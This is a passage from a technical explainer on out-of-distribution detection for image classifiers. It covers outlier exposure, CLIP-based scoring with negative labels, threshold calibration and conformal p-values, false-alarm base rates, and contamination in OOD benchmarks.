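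Variety mattered more than quantity. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images hardly reduced performance, but a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with only the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers barely improved on the baseline. Noisy copies of the training images didn't work either, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. In the text experiments, outliers that differed superficially from the training text gave the network an easy cue, which weakened the detector.

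Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the idea to a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, which had the usual fault of assigning higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its training data. Penalising high likelihoods on outliers raised its AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose only from 0.524 to 0.685.

### An extra class for everything else

A more direct approach is to give the classifier another class, "none of these", and train it with the outliers as examples of that class. Suppose the fox still gets logits of 0.5 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", but now gets 3.0 for "none of these". The probabilities become 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69, and the system rejects the fox. OpenMax also adds such a class, but calculates its logit from distances after training, whereas here the network learns to produce the logit from examples.

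The data requirement is the same as for outlier exposure, unless the known classes can act as outliers for one another. MOS, a method from 2021, sorts the classes into groups and adds an extra class to each group, so an image from one group can serve as an outlier for the others. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that MOS, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, had an average FPR@95 of 40.0% over four sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from 9.3% on nature photographs to 60.4% on textures. Two vision transformers fine-tuned on the same classes, with another detection method, averaged 45.1% and 43.7%. The networks also differed, so the extra class may not explain MOS's lower average.

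Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject class less competitive than ordinary classifiers trained with outlier exposure. The two methods use different losses, but *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that both effectively combine the probability that an input comes from the known data with the probability of each class if it does. A binary detector that separates known data from outliers also performed well in that analysis when it was trained together with the classifier.

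### Making outliers near the boundary

If suitable outliers aren't available, a system can generate them from the known data. Outliers just beyond the edge of the known classes may give the network a tighter boundary than random pictures from the web would. "Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples" (2018) proposed an early version, in which a generative network makes images near the classifier's decision boundary while the classifier learns to be unsure about them.

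Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated outliers with real ones. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.881 for the softmax baseline, 0.896 with generated outliers and 0.972 after further training on real ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. They used the generator's default settings, whereas its inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of unfamiliar image. This put the generator at a disadvantage but made the test closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

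Later methods generate feature vectors instead of images. According to Lu and colleagues, VOS takes them from regions where the known classes have low likelihood, while NPOS makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and starts from examples near their edge. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, tested both methods on versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. Average FPR@95 was 41.3% for VOS and 37.9% for NPOS, compared with 39.9% for the energy score without synthetic outliers. NPOS did better than the energy score on nature photographs and textures but worse on both sets of scenes, and its average AUROC was slightly lower. A team that already uses the energy score would gain little from the extra training.

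Generating outliers around the edge of the "dog" class also can't help the network detect a fox whose features lie well inside that class. Training on a real photograph of a fox labelled as an outlier at least pushes the network toward learning features that separate foxes from dogs.

### Scoring an image against the known names

CLIP makes it possible to describe the known classes in words alone. Its image and text encoders turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they match. Jiang and colleagues put typical values at about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one.

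Maximum concept matching (MCM), the method that Ming and colleagues proposed, compares an image with a phrase such as "this is a photo of a cat" for each known class. If s_c is the similarity to class c and τ is a temperature,

MCM score = max over c of exp(s_c/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

A low score means no known class name matches the image clearly better than the others, so the system flags the image. MCM needs only CLIP and the class names, not training images.

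CLIP classifiers usually set the temperature τ to about 0.01, but MCM uses 1. At that temperature, the score mainly measures how far the best similarity is above the average. Suppose there are 100 known names and two images both have a best similarity of 0.25. The first has similarities of 0.15 to the other 99 names, and the second has 0.21. Maximum similarity alone can't separate the images, but their MCM scores are 0.0110 and 0.0104. The scores are small because the softmax values for all 100 names sum to 1, but detection depends only on whether a score is above the threshold.

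With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, using the largest similarity without softmax gave an average FPR@95 of 69.1%, and MCM reduced that to 42.7%. With the larger CLIP-L, MCM reached 38.2%. Ming and colleagues also trained a final layer on CLIP-L's image features with the ImageNet labels. This raised accuracy on the known classes from 73.3% to 84.1%, but the softmax baseline on the trained classifier had an FPR@95 of 53.7%, much worse than MCM's. The energy score on the same classifier had an FPR@95 of 29.4%, so MCM isn't necessarily the best choice for a team that has labelled images.

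### Adding names for things outside the list

MCM compares only known names with one another. If the list contains "cat" and "dog", a fox can stand out as a dog because nothing else on the list fits it. NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, adds negative names, which are words for things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

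NegLabel score = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s/τ)), with τ = 0.01.

If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the one known name and 0.31 to the one negative name, its score at a temperature of 0.01 is e²⁸/(e²⁸ + e³¹) = 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047. A difference of 0.03 therefore leaves the known name with less than 5% of the total. Swapping the two similarities would give 0.953. At a temperature of 1, the original score would be 0.493, because exp(0.28) and exp(0.31) are nearly equal.

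Adding up the scores for the known names also helps when CLIP scores two of them similarly. If a blurred photograph could show a husky or a malamute, MCM's score falls, but NegLabel counts both breeds as known. Jiang and colleagues found that NegLabel held up much better than MCM on versions of ImageNet with altered styles, a form of covariate shift.

NegLabel uses 10,000 negative names by default, and weak matches can add up. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to its correct known name and 0.20 to every negative name. Scoring it against all 10,000 at once would lower the score to 0.23. NegLabel therefore divides the negative names into 100 groups of 100, calculates a score for each group and averages the results, which gives 0.97 here. With grouping, a single match affects only one group, whether it is accidental or correct. If "fox" is the only negative name that fits a fox, it lowers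 the average by just 0.01. The method works best when unfamiliar images match many of the negative names more closely than familiar images do.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list of negative names by counting matches. Suppose each negative name has a 1% chance of matching a familiar image and a 1.5% chance of matching an unfamiliar one. With 100 names, the expected counts are 1 and 1.5, and random variation of about 1 hides the difference. With 10,000 names, the expected counts are 100 and 150, and the variation is only 10 to 12. This assumes that the matches are independent, which becomes less realistic as more words with similar meanings are added to the list.

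The table gives FPR@95 in percent from their tests of a medium-sized CLIP, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones.

| Method | Nature photographs | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 58.5 | 43.9 |
| CLIPN | 23.9 | 26.2 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 31.1 |
| NegLabel | 1.9 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 25.4 |

CLIPN, a 2023 method, trains an extra text encoder on a large dataset to represent "not this class". It beats NegLabel on Places and textures. NegLabel has the better average, but its lead depends heavily on the nature photographs. NegLabel takes its negative names from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that lists many plants and animals, which probably helps on those photographs.

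### Choosing the negative names

NegLabel starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps the 10,000 that are furthest in meaning from the names of the known classes. When it measures a word's distance from those names, it ignores the closest 5% of them so that one odd class name doesn't distort the choice.

This procedure gave an average FPR@95 of 25.4%, compared with 34.7% for 10,000 words chosen at random. The procedure's average rose to 36.1% with only 1,000 words. It also rose with 50,000 words, to 31.7%, because a longer list has to include words closer to the known classes.

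The procedure is awkward for near-OOD inputs. For a cat-and-dog classifier, "fox" is one of the words it is most likely to leave out, because its meaning is close to that of "dog". Keeping "fox" would help flag foxes but could also cause false alarms on fox-like dogs.

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for close names deliberately. Their method, EOE, asks a language model for names and adapts the request to the expected unknowns:

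- For far-OOD inputs, the model summarises the known classes into broad categories, then lists unrelated things that look like those categories.
- For near-OOD inputs, it suggests visually similar things for each known class.
- For fine-grained tasks, such as telling known bird species from unknown ones, it lists other species of the same type.

EOE compares text to remove suggested names that duplicate known ones, so it could keep a synonym such as "hound" as a negative name even when "dog" is a known name. Its score is the highest softmax probability among the known names minus 0.25 times the highest among the suggested names.

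On four small sets of known classes (birds, cars, food and pets), EOE's average FPR@95 on far-OOD images was 0.2%, compared with 2.7% for MCM. These tests are too easy to be very informative, since the maximum similarity alone had an FPR@95 of 0.7%. The reported improvement in FPR@95 was 12.7 points with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but only 2.1 points on near-OOD tests and 3.6 on fine-grained ones. When Cao and colleagues supplied the true names of the unknown classes, the average FPR@95 on textures fell from 0.6% to 0.2%, so the language model's guesses were good but not perfect.

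Three papers from 2026 try to improve how these names are chosen. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* argues that rules for picking words from a general vocabulary misjudge how some words are related in meaning, and adjusts for the resulting bias. InterNeg tries to make the selection of negative texts consistent with the image-text distance that the detector later uses. *NegAS*, which detects unknown objects within larger images, combines the two sources of names by asking a language model for candidates and then keeping those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known names. Taken literally, that rule could keep "wolf" for a system that knows "dog" and "aeroplane", because "wolf" has a low similarity to "aeroplane".

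### What is unknown to a model trained on the web?

Under the task-based definition from Miyai and colleagues, a fox can be unknown even if CLIP has learned what foxes look like. Negative names depend on that learning, because adding the name "fox" can help keep a picture of a fox from being matched to "dog" only if CLIP can recognize foxes. An input that the model can't connect with any name is a different kind of unknown.

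OODConceptBench, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues that showed such wide differences in recognition between models, is meant to cover concepts of that second kind. The team wrote 560 phrases in seven categories, including concepts affected by change over time, fictional things, cultural gaps, fine textures, and images whose text contradicts what they show. They collected images from web searches and image generators, then used an early CLIP model to remove those close to common ImageNet classes or to a set of rarer classes. The remaining images make up the full benchmark, and a harder subset contains the 14,285 that the same CLIP model matched least well with their own phrases.

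All 37 models recognised fewer concepts in the harder subset than in the full benchmark. This drop was inevitable for the model used to select the subset, but not for the others. The models' average recognition rate in the subset ranged from 24.6% for fine textures to 68.9% for fictional things.

Newer models weren't consistently better. On the full benchmark, average recognition was 61.6% for models from 2021, 73.6% for 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025. These averages don't establish a trend, because the 2023 group includes some very weak models trained on little data, and the 2024 and 2025 groups have only three and four models. On the harder subset, recognition rose from 22.8% in 2021 to 52.4% in 2025, but that comparison favours the newer models because all five models from 2021 belong to the same OpenAI family as the one that selected the images. Between 2021 and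 2025, recognition of cultural concepts on the full benchmark fell by 11.6 points, while recognition of concepts affected by time rose by 23.8.

Luo and colleagues also ran a conventional detection test with photographs of cats and dogs as the known data. AUROC was 0.830 on the full benchmark and 0.831 on the harder subset, so the detector separated benchmark images from pet photographs almost equally well in both, even though the models recognised far fewer concepts in the subset. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, AUROC was about 0.40, worse than chance. Whether an image falls outside the task is therefore separate from whether its content is unfamiliar to the model, and a detector's score for the first doesn't measure the second.

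Example images may still help when names fail. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's frozen image features to separate benchmark images from ordinary ones. Accuracy on the harder subset rose from 60.3% with one example of each kind to 86.7% with 30. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in style, since many of the benchmark images are computer-generated. But the results suggest that CLIP's features can contain useful information about an object even when its name is a poor match.

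## Setting the threshold and counting the false alarms

The threshold for an OOD score sets the balance between false alarms (ID inputs that the system flags) and misses (OOD inputs that it accepts). Raising the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold from familiar data

The usual procedure needs no OOD inputs:

1. Set aside some ID inputs before training, and don't use them to train the network or fit the score.
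2. Run the finished detector on them and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what share of ID inputs the system can afford to flag.
4. Place the threshold so that this share of the scores falls below it.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a share of 5%, the threshold goes just above the 50th-lowest score. The share should reflect the work that alarms create. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and the reviewers can look at 200, the system can flag at most 2%, and those 200 have to include the real OOD inputs as well as the false alarms.

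Training inputs are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the network has already fitted them, so they tend to look more familiar than new inputs from the same source. In the extreme case, where the score is the distance to the nearest stored example, every stored example scores zero, and a threshold based on those scores would flag practically everything new. The 5% false-alarm rate is also only an average, and the system may flag a rare group such as hairless cats much more often.

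*The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for OOD inputs, points out that ID data are enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses also requires OOD data. For example, held-out photographs of cats and dogs can't be used to estimate how many foxes the test will fail to flag.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of the other 9,900. The detector then raises 495 false alarms. If its FPR@95 is 65%, it catches 35 of the OOD inputs, so 35 of its 530 alarms are real, or 6.6%. If its FPR@95 is 17%, it catches 83, and 14.4% of its alarms are real. Published tests report FPR@95 values both this high and this low. The table shows how the results change with the share of OOD inputs.

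| OOD inputs among 10,000 | False alarms | Real alarms, FPR@95 of 65% | Real alarms, FPR@95 of 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 495 | 35 (6.6% of alarms) | 83 (14.4%) |
| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 350 (43.8%) | 830 (64.8%) |
| 5,000 (50%) | 250 | 1,750 (87.5%) | 4,150 (94.3%) |

Every row uses the same detectors. When 1% of inputs are OOD, even if a detector caught all 100 of them, only 16.8% of its alarms would be real at this threshold. For half the alarms to be real, the better detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of ID inputs, and a threshold that strict would also miss some of the 83 OOD inputs it now catches.

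The inputs that pass look much better. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give the share of accepted inputs that are ID as

(1 − π)φ / ((1 − π)φ + πρ),

where π is the share of all inputs that are OOD, φ the share of ID inputs accepted and ρ the share of OOD inputs accepted. With 1% OOD inputs, this is 99.3% for the weaker detector and 99.8% for the better one. But it would be 99% with no detector at all, so whether the alarms are worth the trouble depends on how much harm a miss does.

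### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for deciding when a classifier should reject an input because of cost. In the version that Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty*, use, a correct label costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If p is the top class probability, predicting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − p > c, so the rule is to reject when

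p < 1 − c.

If asking a person is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, c is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8. When some mistakes are worse than others, the expected loss replaces 1 − p, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021).

The rule assumes the probabilities are right, at least near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. But an error that moves an input across the cut-off changes the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

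Even perfect probabilities wouldn't make the rule work for unknown classes. Suppose we knew the true probabilities that each of these images shows a cat, a dog or a fox. A cat-and-dog classifier leaves out the fox probability and rescales the other two to sum to one.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Top probability, cat or dog only | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Reject |
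| Fox, curled up | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Reject |
| Fox, side view | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Label "dog" |

The rule treats the blurred pet and the curled-up fox alike, and it accepts the other fox because that one looks more like a dog than a cat. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove that in some cases no cut-off on the top probability matches the best possible rule. They add that the maximum logit can fail too, because it also contains no information about where OOD inputs lie.

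### A cost rule for unknown inputs

To decide about unknowns, the system has to compare how likely the input is under each source. Let p_O(x) be the probability density of input x among OOD inputs and p_I(x) its density among ID inputs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50 more than catching the same input would. Apart from a common factor, accepting x has an expected cost of 50 × π × p_O(x), and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − π) × p_I(x). With odds of 1 to 99 that an input is OOD, flagging is cheaper when

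p_O(x) / p_I(x) > (99/1) × (1/50) = 1.98.

So the system should flag an input when its score is at least about twice as likely under OOD as under ID. An input exactly at that limit has only a 1 in 51 chance of being OOD, so a queue of mostly false alarms can be the right result. If 10% of inputs were OOD, the limit would drop to 9/50 = 0.18, and the system should flag even an input whose score is five times as likely under ID as under OOD.

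With the same costs, accepting all 10,000 inputs in the base-rate example costs 100 × 50 = 5,000. The weaker detector costs 495 + 65 × 50 = 3,745 and the better one costs 1,345. If a miss costs only 5, accepting everything costs 500, while the weaker detector costs 820 and the better one 580, so both are worse than no detector, at least at that threshold.

Franc and colleagues derive a rule that covers ambiguity as well. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing M, it rejects x when

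r(x) + M × (π/(1 − π)) × p_O(x)/p_I(x) > 1,

where r(x) is the expected cost of a wrong label if x is ID. If OOD inputs never occur, only r(x) is left and the rule becomes Chow's. Narasimhan and colleagues obtain a rule of the same form.

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 5 and an input has a top probability of 0.9 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The input passes both checks separately, because its top probability is above Chow's cut-off of 0.8 and its likelihood ratio is below the limit of 1.98. But r(x) is 0.5 and the other term is 0.76, and their sum of 1.26 is high enough to reject the input. Feng and colleagues instead check for novelty first and then for ambiguity among the inputs that pass. This is simpler, but it accepts inputs that are moderately suspicious on both counts. The false alarms also add up, since two checks that each flag 5% of ID inputs can flag up to 10% between them.

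In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues required the system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the likelihood ratio alone, the error rate on accepted ID inputs was 15.7%, and the combined score reduced it to 13.3%. The expected classification error alone couldn't meet the limits.

In practice, p_O is hard to estimate because nobody has a representative sample of everything unknown. A team that has kept its past OOD inputs can estimate the ratio within a given range of scores. If 4% of those inputs and 1% of ID inputs fall in the range, the ratio there is 4. This works only if future unknowns resemble past ones. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best rule from ID inputs alone.

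### Conformal p-values

False alarms are easier to control than total cost, and conformal p-values do it with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new input x with the scores of n held-out ID inputs, called the calibration set:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1).

If 29 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than x, then p(x) = 30/1,000 = 0.03. The system flags x when p(x) is at or below a chosen level α, such as 0.05. The chance that it flags a new ID input is at most α, because the input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking and so has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. The argument works for any score and any network, but it requires the calibration inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that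 they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000 = 0.001, even for an input that scores far below all of them. A system that flags only p-values below 0.001 would therefore never flag anything.

The guarantee doesn't cover misses. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it but catch only 5% of the OOD inputs. A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the input is ID. In the base-rate example with 1% OOD inputs, between 86% and 93% of the inputs with p-values up to 0.05 are ID.

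The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while most teams have just one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the real false-alarm rate for a single set. At a 5% target, this distribution implies a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets of 999 inputs. With 99 inputs, the range is about 1.7% to 10%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) proposes searching for a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 999 inputs, a 5% target and a probability of 90%, the cut-off is 0.041.

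A variant calculates a p-value for each known label and keeps the labels whose p-values exceed the cut-off. When there are two classes, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining labels to separate inputs rejected as ambiguous from those rejected as novel. With a cut-off of 0.05, p-values of 0.30 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog" leave both labels, so the input is ambiguous. Values of 0.01 and 0.03 leave neither, which suggests the input is novel. A fox that gets 0.40 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat" is still classified as a dog.

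### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A team with a large batch of inputs may care less about the share of ID inputs flagged than about the share of flags that are wrong. The expected value of that second share is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below α:

1. Sort the p-values of all m inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × α/m.
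3. Flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose ten inputs have sorted p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.028, 0.060 and six values above 0.2, and the target is 10%. The limits rise in steps of 0.01, so the third value passes (0.028 is below 0.03) and the fourth doesn't (0.060 is above 0.04). The procedure flags the first three inputs.

Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unusual set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets. However, this dependence makes Fisher's test, a common way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, unreliable. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and a batch three times the size of a large calibration set, the test's actual rate is about 20.5%.

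The smallest possible p-value matters much more here. With 999 calibration inputs, it is 0.001. With 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, the r-th limit is r × 0.00001, so a p-value of 0.001 passes only if r is at least 100. About ten ID inputs will have that p-value by chance, so about 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would also have to score below the entire calibration set. Otherwise, the procedure would probably flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and ten inputs with that p-value are enough for the procedure to flag them.

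### When familiar data drift

Conformal guarantees fail when ID inputs change after calibration, because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the lowest 5%. If a new camera lowers all the scores by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 12.6% of ID inputs, which raises the false alarms in the base-rate example from 495 to about 1,250, although every label is still correct. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift.

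In the single-author preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured false-alarm rates in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated once on ID training data, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, flagged 19.4% of ID test inputs. Calibrating on held-out test data lowered this to 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift, mainly a change in how widely the features vary. Some of the gap may instead come from calibrating on data that the networks had trained on.

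Recalibrating the threshold on recent inputs is an imperfect remedy because some of those inputs are OOD. If 10% of recent inputs are OOD and the system always flags the lowest-scoring 5%, it misses at least half of the OOD inputs, however good the score is.

Letting a detector learn from its own flags can make detection worse. Some detectors store the inputs that look most unfamiliar and use them as examples of OOD data. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, they store unusual ID inputs instead. Similar ID inputs then look unfamiliar too and are more likely to be stored. In streams where OOD inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, Balachandran found that over 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were ID, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Judging new examples only against a fixed set of ID data stopped this, but the added examples didn't improve detection.

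Balachandran also proposes a way to reset the threshold without labels, by estimating how many recent inputs are OOD and correcting for them. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the method averaged 4.2% in the tests affected by drift. In the median case, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with the true labels.

No method without labels can avoid such a loss entirely. Suppose more inputs than usual start to get low scores. Either the ID data have drifted, or OOD inputs that look exactly like the most unusual α of ID inputs have arrived. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so the system must flag the same inputs. To be safe under drift, it can flag at most a share α of everything. But if the cause is OOD inputs, the suspicious region holds a share π + α(1 − π), so the system catches at most

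α / (π + α(1 − π))

of them. With a 5% target, this limit is 84% when 1% of inputs are OOD and 34% when 10% are.

Labels can distinguish the two cases. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback during operation to re-estimate the threshold and keep an error rate below a set limit. For a simple recalibration, people can label a random sample of recent inputs and recompute the threshold from those that are ID. The sample has to include both accepted and flagged inputs, because flagged inputs alone don't show what share of ID inputs the system flags.

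## Testing a detector and reading the results

A detector's score can depend more on the unknown images in the test than on the method. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best FPR@95 was 1.2% when the unknowns were plants from the iNaturalist website, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the paper's own new test set. A published score therefore means little unless you know what the unknowns were, how the researchers chose them, and whether they were really unknown.

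### Building the test

For a cat-and-dog classifier, a sound test could follow these steps:

1. Collect near unknowns, such as foxes and wolves, and far ones, such as aeroplanes and teapots, and keep the two groups apart.
2. Look at every image and remove any that shows a cat or a dog, even in the background.
3. Set aside some unknowns of other kinds for choosing the detector's settings, such as k in a nearest-neighbour score.
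4. Set the threshold on familiar images, at the false-alarm rate the system will use in practice.
5. Report the misses for each unknown class as well as the average.

The first step matters because an average over near and far unknowns depends on how many of each the test set contains. If a detector misses 70% of near unknowns and 10% of far ones, it misses 40% of a set with equal numbers of each, but only 16% of a set with nine far unknowns for every near one.

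The third step prevents the common mistake of choosing settings on the same unknowns that appear in the final test. The fourth is easy to overlook because papers almost always report FPR@95. It matters because the detector that does best at that threshold may not do best at the one the system will use.

Results per class can reveal failures that an average hides. On NINCO, which has 64 unknown classes, the best combination in *In or Out?* was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, often as bagels. With about 92 images per class, such figures can be off by up to 10 points, but even an error that large would leave most of the fur seals accepted. On the same network, the maximum logit had a better average than the softmax baseline mainly because it did better on easy classes, and it was no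 better on the hard ones.

The same paper recommends reporting results on simple artificial images separately, and counting a detector as failing if it accepts more than 10% of any one kind. With that transformer, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one, which would matter if a camera produced overexposed images.

### Rankings that don't carry over

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the OpenOOD benchmark. It reviews the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers, finds no consistent choice of data, and compares about 40 methods under common rules. Detectors could be tuned only on unknown inputs from a separate validation set, and methods that trained on outliers had to use categories absent from the test.

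When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide the unknowns this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well detectors did on them. The gap in detector performance between near and far on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the sorting.

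The table gives AUROC for five of the scores, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
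| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. On near unknowns, the nearest-neighbour score is the best for CIFAR-10 and the worst for ImageNet. The two halves of the table differ in both images and network, so either could explain the changes in ranking.

On ImageNet, ASH improved on the baseline by 0.105 for far unknowns but by only 0.022 for near ones. Adding AugMix, which trains the network on blends of altered images, helped more with near unknowns, raising ASH's result from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest of any combination.

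A test can be unfair even when the training outliers and the test unknowns come from separate categories. Outlier exposure raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.803 to 0.883, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resembled one of the near test sets. AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814 on far unknowns, which looked quite different from those outliers.

They also tested what happens when the familiar images include corrupted, restyled and newly collected versions of the known classes. Near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and the softmax baseline dropped from 0.760 to 0.608. (The benchmark treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR@95 values aren't comparable with those given here.)

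### Known objects among the "unknowns"

The NINCO paper examined 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet and found known objects in every set. Some overlaps came from whole classes, such as the hayfields in Places, since "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, a known object happened to be in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife.

If q is the share of images that show known objects, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its true false positive rate, the test reports

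measured FPR = q × a + (1 − q) × f.

In the Species test set, 57% of the images contain known objects (q = 0.57). Suppose a strong detector accepts 90% of these images and 10% of the real unknowns. Its measured miss rate is 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.1 = 55.6%. A weak detector that accepts 30% of both has a measured miss rate of 30%, so it looks much better even though it misses three times as many real unknowns.

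*In or Out?* gives an example of this using a photograph of a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, in front of some oranges. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted that as a missed detection. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted that as a correct detection.

The next table combines the shares from that inspection with Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L. The last column covers only the inspected images that passed the check. Each FPR@95 is the lowest among the 21 detectors.

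| Test set | Images with known objects | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
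| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The cleaned samples have between 151 and 383 images each, so the figures in the last column can be off by up to about 6 points. Some of the changes are still too large to be due to chance. For example, SSB-easy looked almost as hard as SSB-hard before cleaning, but was much easier afterwards.

Choosing the best detector on a contaminated set can also favour one that wrongly flags images of known objects. About 60% of the Places images show a known object, but the top-scoring detector accepted only 25% of the whole set. It must therefore have flagged around half or more of the images with known objects, and those flags improved its score.

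This also affects the ImageNet results from OpenOOD v1.5. Its near-OOD score averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard, and about two in five SSB-hard images contain something the classifier is supposed to recognise.

NINCO avoids the problem because its makers inspected all 5,879 images by hand. They viewed each image alongside a network's five best guesses, since nobody can keep ImageNet's 1,000 classes in mind. They also interpreted class names broadly. For example, ImageNet's "orangutan" class has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans too because "orangutan" describes both species.

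### A new class or just a new look?

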